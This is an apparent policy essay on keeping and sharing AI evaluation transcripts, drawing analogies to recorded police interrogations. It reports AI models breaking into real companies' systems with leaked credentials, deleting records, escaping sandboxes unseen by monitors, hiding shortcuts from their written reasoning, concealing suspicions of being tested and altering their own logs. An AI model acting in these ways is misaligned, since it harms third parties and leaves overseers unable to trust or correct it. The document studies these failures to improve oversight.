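### What written reasoning can leave out

Unlike an interrogation tape, a model's transcript often contains text that looks like a record of the model's thoughts. Readers may give this text too much weight.

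Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to its plan to publish malicious software, with and without added evidence that the target was real. The evidence increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time in both cases.

AISI's researchers found a similar mismatch when they built simulated versions of their test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed similar results.

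Models are also becoming able to do more without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can leave out under instruction,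 but AISI gave no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

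Investigators who knew they were being recorded were less likely to play down the offense. A detective who stops saying such things has stopped using the tactic, but a model can stop writing about a shortcut and still take it. A detective can get around the camera by making a promise in the car, but that leaves at least a known period with no recording, whereas a model's written reasoning may have no visible gap.

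The comparison with interrogation tapes is limited because Google's penalty changed the model, whereas a camera only records the detective. A model may learn to hide things if a developer penalizes it for what readers find in its reasoning. Storing and reading transcripts does not by itself train a model to hide anything.

Written reasoning is unreliable, which weakens the case for treating a transcript as an explanation of what a model did, but this is not a good reason to keep only the actions. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested had no safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed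 in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Questioning a model afterwards

Researchers can also pause a stored transcript and insert a question, as if someone had interrupted the model to ask what it was doing. This is when a model evaluation most resembles an interrogation, because the wording of the question can affect the answer.

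When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. This was the right answer, but the wording of the follow-up strongly hinted at it.

In a similar test, a questioner told the research model it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and asked whether that was biased. The model at least partly agreed every time. The model was biased, but an agreeable model might also accept a false accusation, as ChatGPT eventually did when Paul Heaton accused it of hacking his email.

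The intended reader can also affect a model's answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the questioner described the answer as a private note.

The research on police reports applies here with little change. A system card that says a model "admitted bias" leaves out important context if it doesn't mention the accusation that came first. Evaluators do have one advantage over detectives, because they can put different questions to separate copies of a model, whereas a suspect remembers the first question when he hears the second.

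### Models that suspect they are being tested

A suspect in custody knows that the police are questioning him. An evaluator often wants to know how a model behaves outside a test, but models often suspect that they are in one. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Models do not always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer (72%) but disclosed it more often (11%). Searching the Opus 4.6 transcripts for the model's own remarks would have missed most of its suspicions.

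Anthropic has therefore looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. The internal evidence linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, which is what readers of the safety results would most want to know.

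Awareness of being tested could make a model behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity tests, however, models seemed more willing to cause harm once they concluded that their surroundings were fake. These findings may be compatible, because a model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but less reason to hold back if it thinks its victims don't exist.

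Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have known it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic and AISI's follow-up tests, but the two organizations disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Transcripts alone may not settle this if the awareness never appears in writing. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings for this reason.

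Bad results are easier to use as evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real systems.

Test awareness makes any record of an evaluation weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. It is still a reason to keep a complete transcript rather than just a score, because the transcript includes any statements the model wrote about possibly being tested and the clues that may have prompted them.

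### Keeping records out of the model's reach

Unlike a suspect, who has no access to the police recorder, an AI agent may be able to access the files that record its actions. METR found that the agents under test had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

Evaluators should therefore have software outside the tested agent's environment write the log, and store it where the agent cannot access it. A separate record, such as the provider's own log of requests, would give investigators something to compare with the main one.

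The usual worry about police recordings is that the officer controls the recorder. An evaluator has to guard against tampering by both its own staff and the model. That risk is a reason to distrust an unprotected transcript, but not a reason to keep only a score, because a score based on an altered transcript could be just as wrong and nobody could check it.

### AI readers with the same faults

Jurors and appeal judges review interrogations they took no part in. With a long evaluation transcript, the first reader is often an AI model, sometimes one closely related to the model under test. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated, and the model METR used tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

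One partial remedy is to show the reader less of the surrounding transcript. Anthropic's research model was less biased when it could not see its own earlier reasoning. Separate copies of the model, shown its observations one at a time, judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet, while the model had drawn that conclusion from only 31% during the session.

Having a different model read the transcript may also help. Anthropic asked several models, just after a key step in the Mythos 5 transcript, whether the reasoning was biased. Mythos 5, judging its own transcript, said yes about 23% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always did. But the question was leading, so the newer models may have been more willing to agree. A model from another company would probably share fewer of the tested model's habits, though the AISI findings suggest that models from several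 providers share some faults.

Anthropic trusts its AI graders more when it compares two versions of a transcript than when it reports a single rate. Suppose a grader misses one-third of all harmful actions. If an edit reduces the true rate from 60% to 30%, the measured rate will fall from 40% to 20%. Both measured rates are too low, but they correctly show that the edit halved the rate. The comparison no longer works if the edit also changes the share of harmful actions the grader misses, which is a real risk when the edit adds a persuasive statement that nothing is real.

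AISI treats the counts from its automated cheating monitor as lower bounds, even after checking the monitor against cases that people had found. That check cannot reveal kinds of cheating that people also missed. Errors by AI readers are a further reason to keep the transcripts after the first analysis, so that someone can reread them with a better method.

### Rights, juries and sentences

Alaska's supreme court required recording in 1985 to protect rights that a suspect has under the state constitution. Hawaii's refused to do so in 1994 but did so in 2025. This argument does not apply to models, which have no legal right to silence or to a lawyer. The case for keeping their transcripts has to rest on the transcripts' usefulness to people who rely on the evaluation results.

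An evaluation also has no jury and no prosecution that has to prove its case, so there is no agreed rule about who should get the benefit of the doubt when a transcript is missing. A cautious reader would want evidence before accepting a developer's claim that a model refused every dangerous request, but might act without a transcript if an evaluator reported that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

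Finally, a false confession can send an innocent person to prison for decades, so that person has a strong reason to demand the recording. A mistaken safety result can also hurt people, but they may never have heard of the evaluation, and they have no defense lawyer to ask for the transcript.

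## Confidentiality and access to complete transcripts

Evaluators and developers have good reasons not to publish complete transcripts. Most of these reasons affect only who should read a transcript, but a few count against keeping it. Someone can steal a stored file, a court can demand it, and it may contain personal data that the evaluator has no right to hold.

### Reasons to limit who reads a transcript

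One reason for confidentiality is test leakage. A published transcript can raise later models' scores without any gain in ability. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't stop an agent with internet access from reading the transcript online. The harm mostly ends when evaluators retire the test, so they can often publish its transcripts after that.

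Transcripts can also contain trade secrets, such as a developer's system prompt, its scaffold and the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not sharing all of the company's safety information. Some of it is commercially sensitive, such as computing and training details, and some could help malicious actors.

A developer gives nothing away by keeping its own transcripts, but an outside evaluator's copy is one more place from which the developer's secrets could leak. In an account of its security practices, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation has its own private copy of the testing software. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak without requiring METR to delete anything.

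Rivals could also use transcripts for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains worked steps as well as answers, which helps explain why providers withhold it. A competitor would gain little from one transcript, but an archive of 100,000 long ones could be a valuable training set. Distillation is therefore a much better argument against releasing an archive than against publishing a few sessions.

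Some transcripts are dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon may produce text that would help someone make one. A working attack on a software flaw is usually safe to publish once the software's users have installed a fix, but instructions for making a pathogen don't become safe in the same way.

A developer that still has the model gains little safety by deleting a transcript with dangerous content, since the model could write similar text again. For an outside evaluator that reaches the model only over the internet, the transcript may be the most dangerous thing it holds. The evaluator could store the dangerous passages separately, under tighter security, and mark in the main log where they belong. Most reviewers could then check the instructions, hints and grading without seeing those passages.

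Publishing transcripts can also harm people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, and Claude Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to get into a security vendor's database. Unedited logs of these runs could expose the first company's users or help someone repeat the break-ins. The attacked companies' privacy justifies withholding the logs only from the public. The companies themselves have an unusually good reason to see them, since they need to know what the model took or changed.

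### Reasons that count against keeping a transcript

Many evaluations use invented customers and contain no personal data, but the log may contain a great deal of it when a model reaches a real system or a test uses real conversations. European data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. An evaluator can often comply by masking names and account numbers in the stored copy. But masking can destroy information that evaluators need. If the question is whether Opus 4.7 should have identified its target as real, the customer records it accessed are part of the evidence.

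Any archive can be stolen, and evaluators are already targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk grows with the number of copies and how long an evaluator keeps them. Theft of a log from an ordinary coding test would do little harm. But if a log contains instructions for making a pathogen, the potential harm could justify deleting those passages once the evaluator has finished its checks, provided it records what it deleted and why.

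Courts can also demand stored logs. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Those were customers' conversations, but a court could demand evaluation transcripts in the same way.

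A developer may prefer not to keep transcripts that an opponent could use against it in court. The risk to the developer is real, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to accept missing records, because a transcript is most damaging when it contains evidence of a serious failure. A police department could have refused to record interrogations on the same grounds, since it loses some cases because of the recordings.

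### How courts share interrogation recordings

In a criminal case, the defense can usually get the recording of an interrogation even when the public can't. The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure require prosecutors to let defendants inspect and copy their own relevant recorded statements on request. Under the 1963 Supreme Court case *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to give the defense any important evidence that favors the accused. The Uniform Law Commission notes that some commentators read *Brady* as creating a duty to preserve such evidence too, and it counts recording as a way to meet that duty.

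If a suspect names a police informant on the recording, the prosecutor can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits what the defense may do with the evidence. The federal rules let a judge deny, restrict or delay disclosure for good cause. An order might let the defense lawyer watch the recording but not copy it or pass it on.

Redaction is a narrower remedy that removes or covers specific passages. When lawyers file documents in a federal criminal case, they must reduce a child's name to initials and a Social Security number to its last four digits. The defense may therefore have the full document while the public court file has a redacted version.

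The model act deals mainly with making and keeping recordings, and none of its 23 sections is devoted to public access. Section 18 gives suspects no right to a recording or a transcript. Delaware's version of the storage rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Handling and preserving an electronic recording*, requires each agency to ensure that recordings are "identified, accessible, and preserved" in line with the state's law on evidence, but it does not specify who may have access.

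Other laws govern public access to the recordings, sometimes strictly. Illinois exempts them from public inspection, as the reporter in *Hosey v. The City of Joliet* discovered. This exemption is in tension with one of the Uniform Law Commission's arguments for recording, that it helps the press and watchdog groups spot abuses of power. They can do so only with the recordings they can see, and many of those will be ones that a lawyer has played in open court.

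Interrogation law sometimes treats secrecy as a reason not to record at all. The model act has an exception for protecting someone's safety or identity, and the Justice Department's policy has one for national security intelligence. An informant may refuse to talk if the wrong people could get hold of a recording. This concern doesn't apply to an AI model, so an evaluator can usually record first and restrict access afterwards.

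The most important difference between police interrogations and AI evaluations is who settles disputes over confidential material. If prosecutors and the defense disagree, a neutral judge can examine the recording and rule. In AI evaluation, the developer usually has the final say because the evaluator has access only on terms the developer accepted.

### Access arrangements in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described its agreement with METR to investigate the four break-ins. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Both sides must agree to extend the inquiry beyond eight weeks, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

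In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers pilots for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for its own pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

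| Arrangement | Who chooses the transcripts | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's incident inquiry at Anthropic | Anthropic assembles them; METR's access extends beyond the incident period | Not covered in Anthropic's summary of the agreement | Not covered in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR, within its employee-like access | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | METR |
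| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Transluce, but only on released models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo Research, with limits on what employees tell it |
| The Mythos 5 incident transcript | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

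The choice of transcripts can change the findings. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Under the new pilot, Transluce can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined to provide, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

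METR's pilot at OpenAI gives it more freedom within a narrower area. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run and refine its searches as it learns more. This should help with the problem it had in the summer, when it at first had to work from files OpenAI had chosen.

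Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model, so similar terms would have kept the public from seeing most of what METR learned about it. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company's safety work, but it is part of OpenAI's governance and cannot replace outside readers.

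Apollo Research's terms, also in Mowshowitz, forbid OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. They also limit what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff. If an employee describes a failure, Apollo Research can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms the account or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so. Stored transcripts are more valuable under this rule because they may supply the independent evidence.

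### What companies have redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, shows how redaction can limit a public report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could speed up its rivals' work.

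METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers might have interpreted it differently, but they have only METR's judgment to rely on. In that respect, the published assessment is a summary record, even though METR saw the underlying evidence.

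A public version can also mislead by being accurate but incomplete, like the investigators' notes on a witness interview. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

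METR has also reviewed redactions directly. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the original text and judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public version. METR had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

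Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to a judge examining sealed evidence. METR could object publicly to a redaction but could not order Anthropic to restore the passage. Reviewing redactions also misses anything a company leaves out of a report from the start, because there is then no redaction to review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) handled confidential material from several companies in two stages. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. Companies may share more under such a process because they control what is released, but the public report can contain only what they agreed to release.

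Answering a question about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the redacted material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered such a review by the company reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as formal oversight. His statement is useful evidence, but readers would still need the extracts to check METR's interpretation of the reasoning.

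### The one incident transcript that Anthropic released

Anthropic's models broke into real systems in seven runs. The company withheld six of the transcripts and published one, from the Mythos 5 run, so that other researchers could build on its analysis.

Anthropic chose which transcript to release, but the one it chose did not flatter the company and came from the incident that worried it most. Central to Anthropic's revised explanation was the claim that Mythos 5 had strong evidence it was on the real internet, and outsiders can now check that claim. They can't check Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 in the same way.

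Anthropic may have withheld the four Opus 4.7 runs to protect the privacy of the company the model attacked. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, which also involved a real company's database and leaked credentials, so harm to third parties does not always rule out publication. Even if Anthropic never publishes the other six transcripts, it could let approved reviewers read them, and METR's inquiry already provides a version of this access.

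### Criticism of company-set terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several AI safety researchers think the November program falls far short of this. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the program as a whole, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a step towards what Altman promised.

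Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need wider access. They used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Evaluators also need records from training and internal use, which are among the records companies most want to keep secret.

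Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its October terms, and METR later showed some willingness to embarrass the company by telling readers how much evidence Anthropic had redacted. But the point about revocable access still applies, since nothing in the published terms would let METR stay if Anthropic wanted it to leave.

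The companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals move faster, which people who worry about AI risk also have reason not to want. Because the same details are commercially valuable, it takes an independent reviewer who can see a redacted passage to tell whether the company redacted it for safety or commercial reasons.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private review is enough, even if the reviewers are independent. Auditing works when a company makes a standard claim that an auditor can confirm or reject. Cotra argues that AI developers don't yet make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Under private review, the public would therefore have to trust the judgment of a few people on questions that experts still dispute.

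This objection is stronger for some uses of transcripts than for others. A reviewer with gated access can reliably report whether an evaluator gave a model a hint or whether a log is missing its last hour. Even Anthropic's own researchers find it much harder to determine whether Mythos 5 "believed" it was in a simulation. For questions like that, publishing even one transcript lets people outside the approved group test their own interpretations.

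## Retention rules for AI evaluations and proposals to change them

Evaluators cannot publish transcripts or offer gated access to them after deleting them. Yet no law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires AI developers to keep complete transcripts of their evaluations. New York came closest with a law signed in December 2025 that required developers to keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, but an amendment removed that requirement three months later.

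### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a company with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

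The law's retention rule for these reports covers only redacted information. A developer that removes information from a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must describe and justify the removal and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule therefore requires the developer to keep a passage that it wrote and then redacted, but not the transcripts of the test sessions that the passage summarizes, unless those were also in the document before redaction.

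New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through three versions. The first, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered "any assessment" of a frontier model. It required the developer to record the tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep that information while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted materials.

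Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version on December 19, 2025. It dropped the annual audit and limited the replication duty to assessments required by the act or by the developer's own safety protocol (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The retention period stayed the same.

Even this duty covered test details, not transcripts. A developer could have kept the scores and what someone would need to repeat the test (the tasks, instructions, scaffold, settings and grading rules), and deleted everything the model wrote. Those records would still have helped outsiders find some mistakes, such as the conflicts between the airline test's written policy and its answer key. They would have been little help with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which depended on an open internet connection that nobody knew about and so nobody would have written down.

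The final law does not include the replication duty. When Hochul signed the bill, she had already agreed with legislators to change it, and she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was criticizing the bill as a whole, and may not have objected to the replication duty in particular. The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the bill's text with one much closer to California's. The final version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to publish summaries and keep redacted information for five years. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

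The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on March 19, 2026. The amendment that moved the date to 2027 came eight days later. Read literally, New York's requirement that developers keep replicable test details was therefore in force for about a week.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The December version of the act allowed penalties ten times as large. The final act's violations include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. They do not expressly include failing to keep redacted information.

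The item about safety frameworks could matter more for transcripts than the retention rule. If a large developer promised in its framework to keep complete transcripts, it would risk a penalty for deleting them. It could later withdraw the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's new AI office can also make rules to implement the act, including extra reporting and publication requirements. The act does not mention retention where it grants this power, so it is unclear whether the office could require developers to keep transcripts.

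### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, and for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must design them to log events automatically while they run, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also keep technical documentation, including test logs and signed, dated test reports, for ten years.

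The automatic logs record how a system operates in use, so they are not evaluation transcripts. The "test logs" are closer to transcripts, but the act does not define the term, so a provider might argue that a list of test cases and pass marks is enough.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

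The rules for general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or in another suitable way.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than either American law. It covers models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on how it ran, prompted and scored each evaluation. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any session that is important for understanding a risk.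 For an agent, a sample can be the whole sequence of steps.

Five sample transcripts will often miss a problem. CAISI, the US testing center, found successful cheating in 4.8% of its transcripts from one cybersecurity test. Five random transcripts from that test would have had only a 22% chance of including a case of successful cheating.

The code also lets the AI Office ask for a larger random sample later. To comply, a developer needs to have kept the transcripts, because rerunning the test would produce different sessions from those in its report. This is the nearest thing in current rules to a duty to keep complete transcripts, but it is indirect and has no set retention period. The code does set minimum periods for descriptions, requiring developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing the model and their documentation of a serious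 incident for at least five. An incident report must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, but the developer does not have to attach the full transcript.

| Rule | What the developer must keep or provide | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries, plus information redacted from them | Five years for redacted information | In force |
| New York, December 2025 version | Test details sufficient for replication | Deployment plus five years | Repealed |
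| New York, final version | Summaries, plus information redacted from them | Five years for redacted information | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test logs and reports; operating logs | Ten years; at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Test details, plus at least five sample sessions per evaluation | Ten years for test details; no period for transcripts | Voluntary |

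All of these duties fall on developers. An independent evaluator such as METR could delete its own transcripts without breaching these duties, though its contract might require it to keep the transcripts.

### What laboratories say they keep

Anthropic's one public statement about retention is in a footnote to its July 2026 account of the break-ins: "We generally store traces for benchmark evaluations." A trace is a record of the steps in a session. The company did not say how long it keeps traces, what they include or what exceptions "generally" allows. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published a comparable statement.

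Anthropic's searches are better evidence of its practice than the footnote. In August, it found the transcript of a break-in from January, so it had kept that transcript for about seven months. The roughly 481 million transcripts it later searched included training sessions and sub-agent logs, which are not benchmark evaluations. However, we cannot tell from these searches how much Anthropic had already deleted.

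Storing transcripts also did not mean that anyone read them. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The same post lists practices that Anthropic now requests from every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic asks them to isolate the test from the internet by default, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network activity as it works. The list does not include keeping the transcript. Adding this would take little extra work, because the monitoring software already receives most of what the transcript would contain.

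Kirgis and colleagues report that three public leaderboards, SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, have begun releasing logs alongside scores. All three test agents on software or command-line tasks.

### Four proposals

One option is to keep every transcript. Any narrower rule requires someone to decide which sessions matter before anyone knows what questions will come up. The developer usually makes that decision, and outsiders cannot check it once the evidence is gone. The European code contains a similar argument for documenting events before an incident, because the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of it. OpenAI lost evidence this way when it replaced the software its agents had used to exchange messages. Cost is a weak objection because text is cheap to store.

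The main difficulty with a rule to keep everything is that the records include instructions for making pathogens and the personal data of people whose systems a model broke into. The rule also has no obvious limit. If it covers training sessions, a large developer has to manage hundreds of millions of records, and a regulator could hardly tell whether any were missing.

A second proposal is to keep complete evaluation logs but restrict who can read them. Kirgis and colleagues provide much of the case for keeping the logs. They recommend community norms that penalize evaluators for skipping log analysis. Evaluators can analyze logs without publishing them, and restricted access lets approved outsiders check the analysis without exposing test answers or trade secrets to everyone else.

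Theft and court orders would remain risks, and the developer would still control access unless the law or a contract gave that power to someone else. A copy held by an independent body would reduce the developer's control but give thieves another target.

A third proposal would require complete transcripts only for high-stakes tests, much as many states require recording only for serious felonies. This would concentrate security and review on the tests where a mistake could do the most harm. It also fits existing laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A legislature could require complete transcripts for any test a developer uses to assess that risk, and exempt ordinary tests of arithmetic or translation, which evaluators can rerun cheaply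 while the model is available.

Police usually know what crime they are investigating before they question a suspect, but an evaluator may not know that a test is dangerous until something goes wrong. Anthropic wrote after the break-ins that a cybersecurity test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". But any sensible list of high-stakes tests would include hacking exercises, so this rule would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack less fully, because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training for weeks before the test where the attack happened.

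The fourth proposal is to check the results, then keep a minimal audit trail and delete the rest. The trail would include the task, the exact model version, the settings, the score, a list of every session and the name of whoever approved the deletion. It could also include a hash of each transcript, a short string calculated from the file. Almost any change to the file changes the hash, so it can show whether a surviving copy is genuine.

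There is a serious case for deleting transcripts. Deletion reduces the security and privacy risks of keeping an archive, and small evaluators may be unable to protect dangerous text for years. Researchers in many fields also trust a result because others can repeat it, without needing a recording of the original experiment. If the model is still available, 1,000 new sessions may reveal more about how it behaves than 100 old ones.

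But the trail is a summary record, so it can be accurate and still omit what an investigator needs. A hash cannot restore a deleted transcript. When a developer withdraws the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

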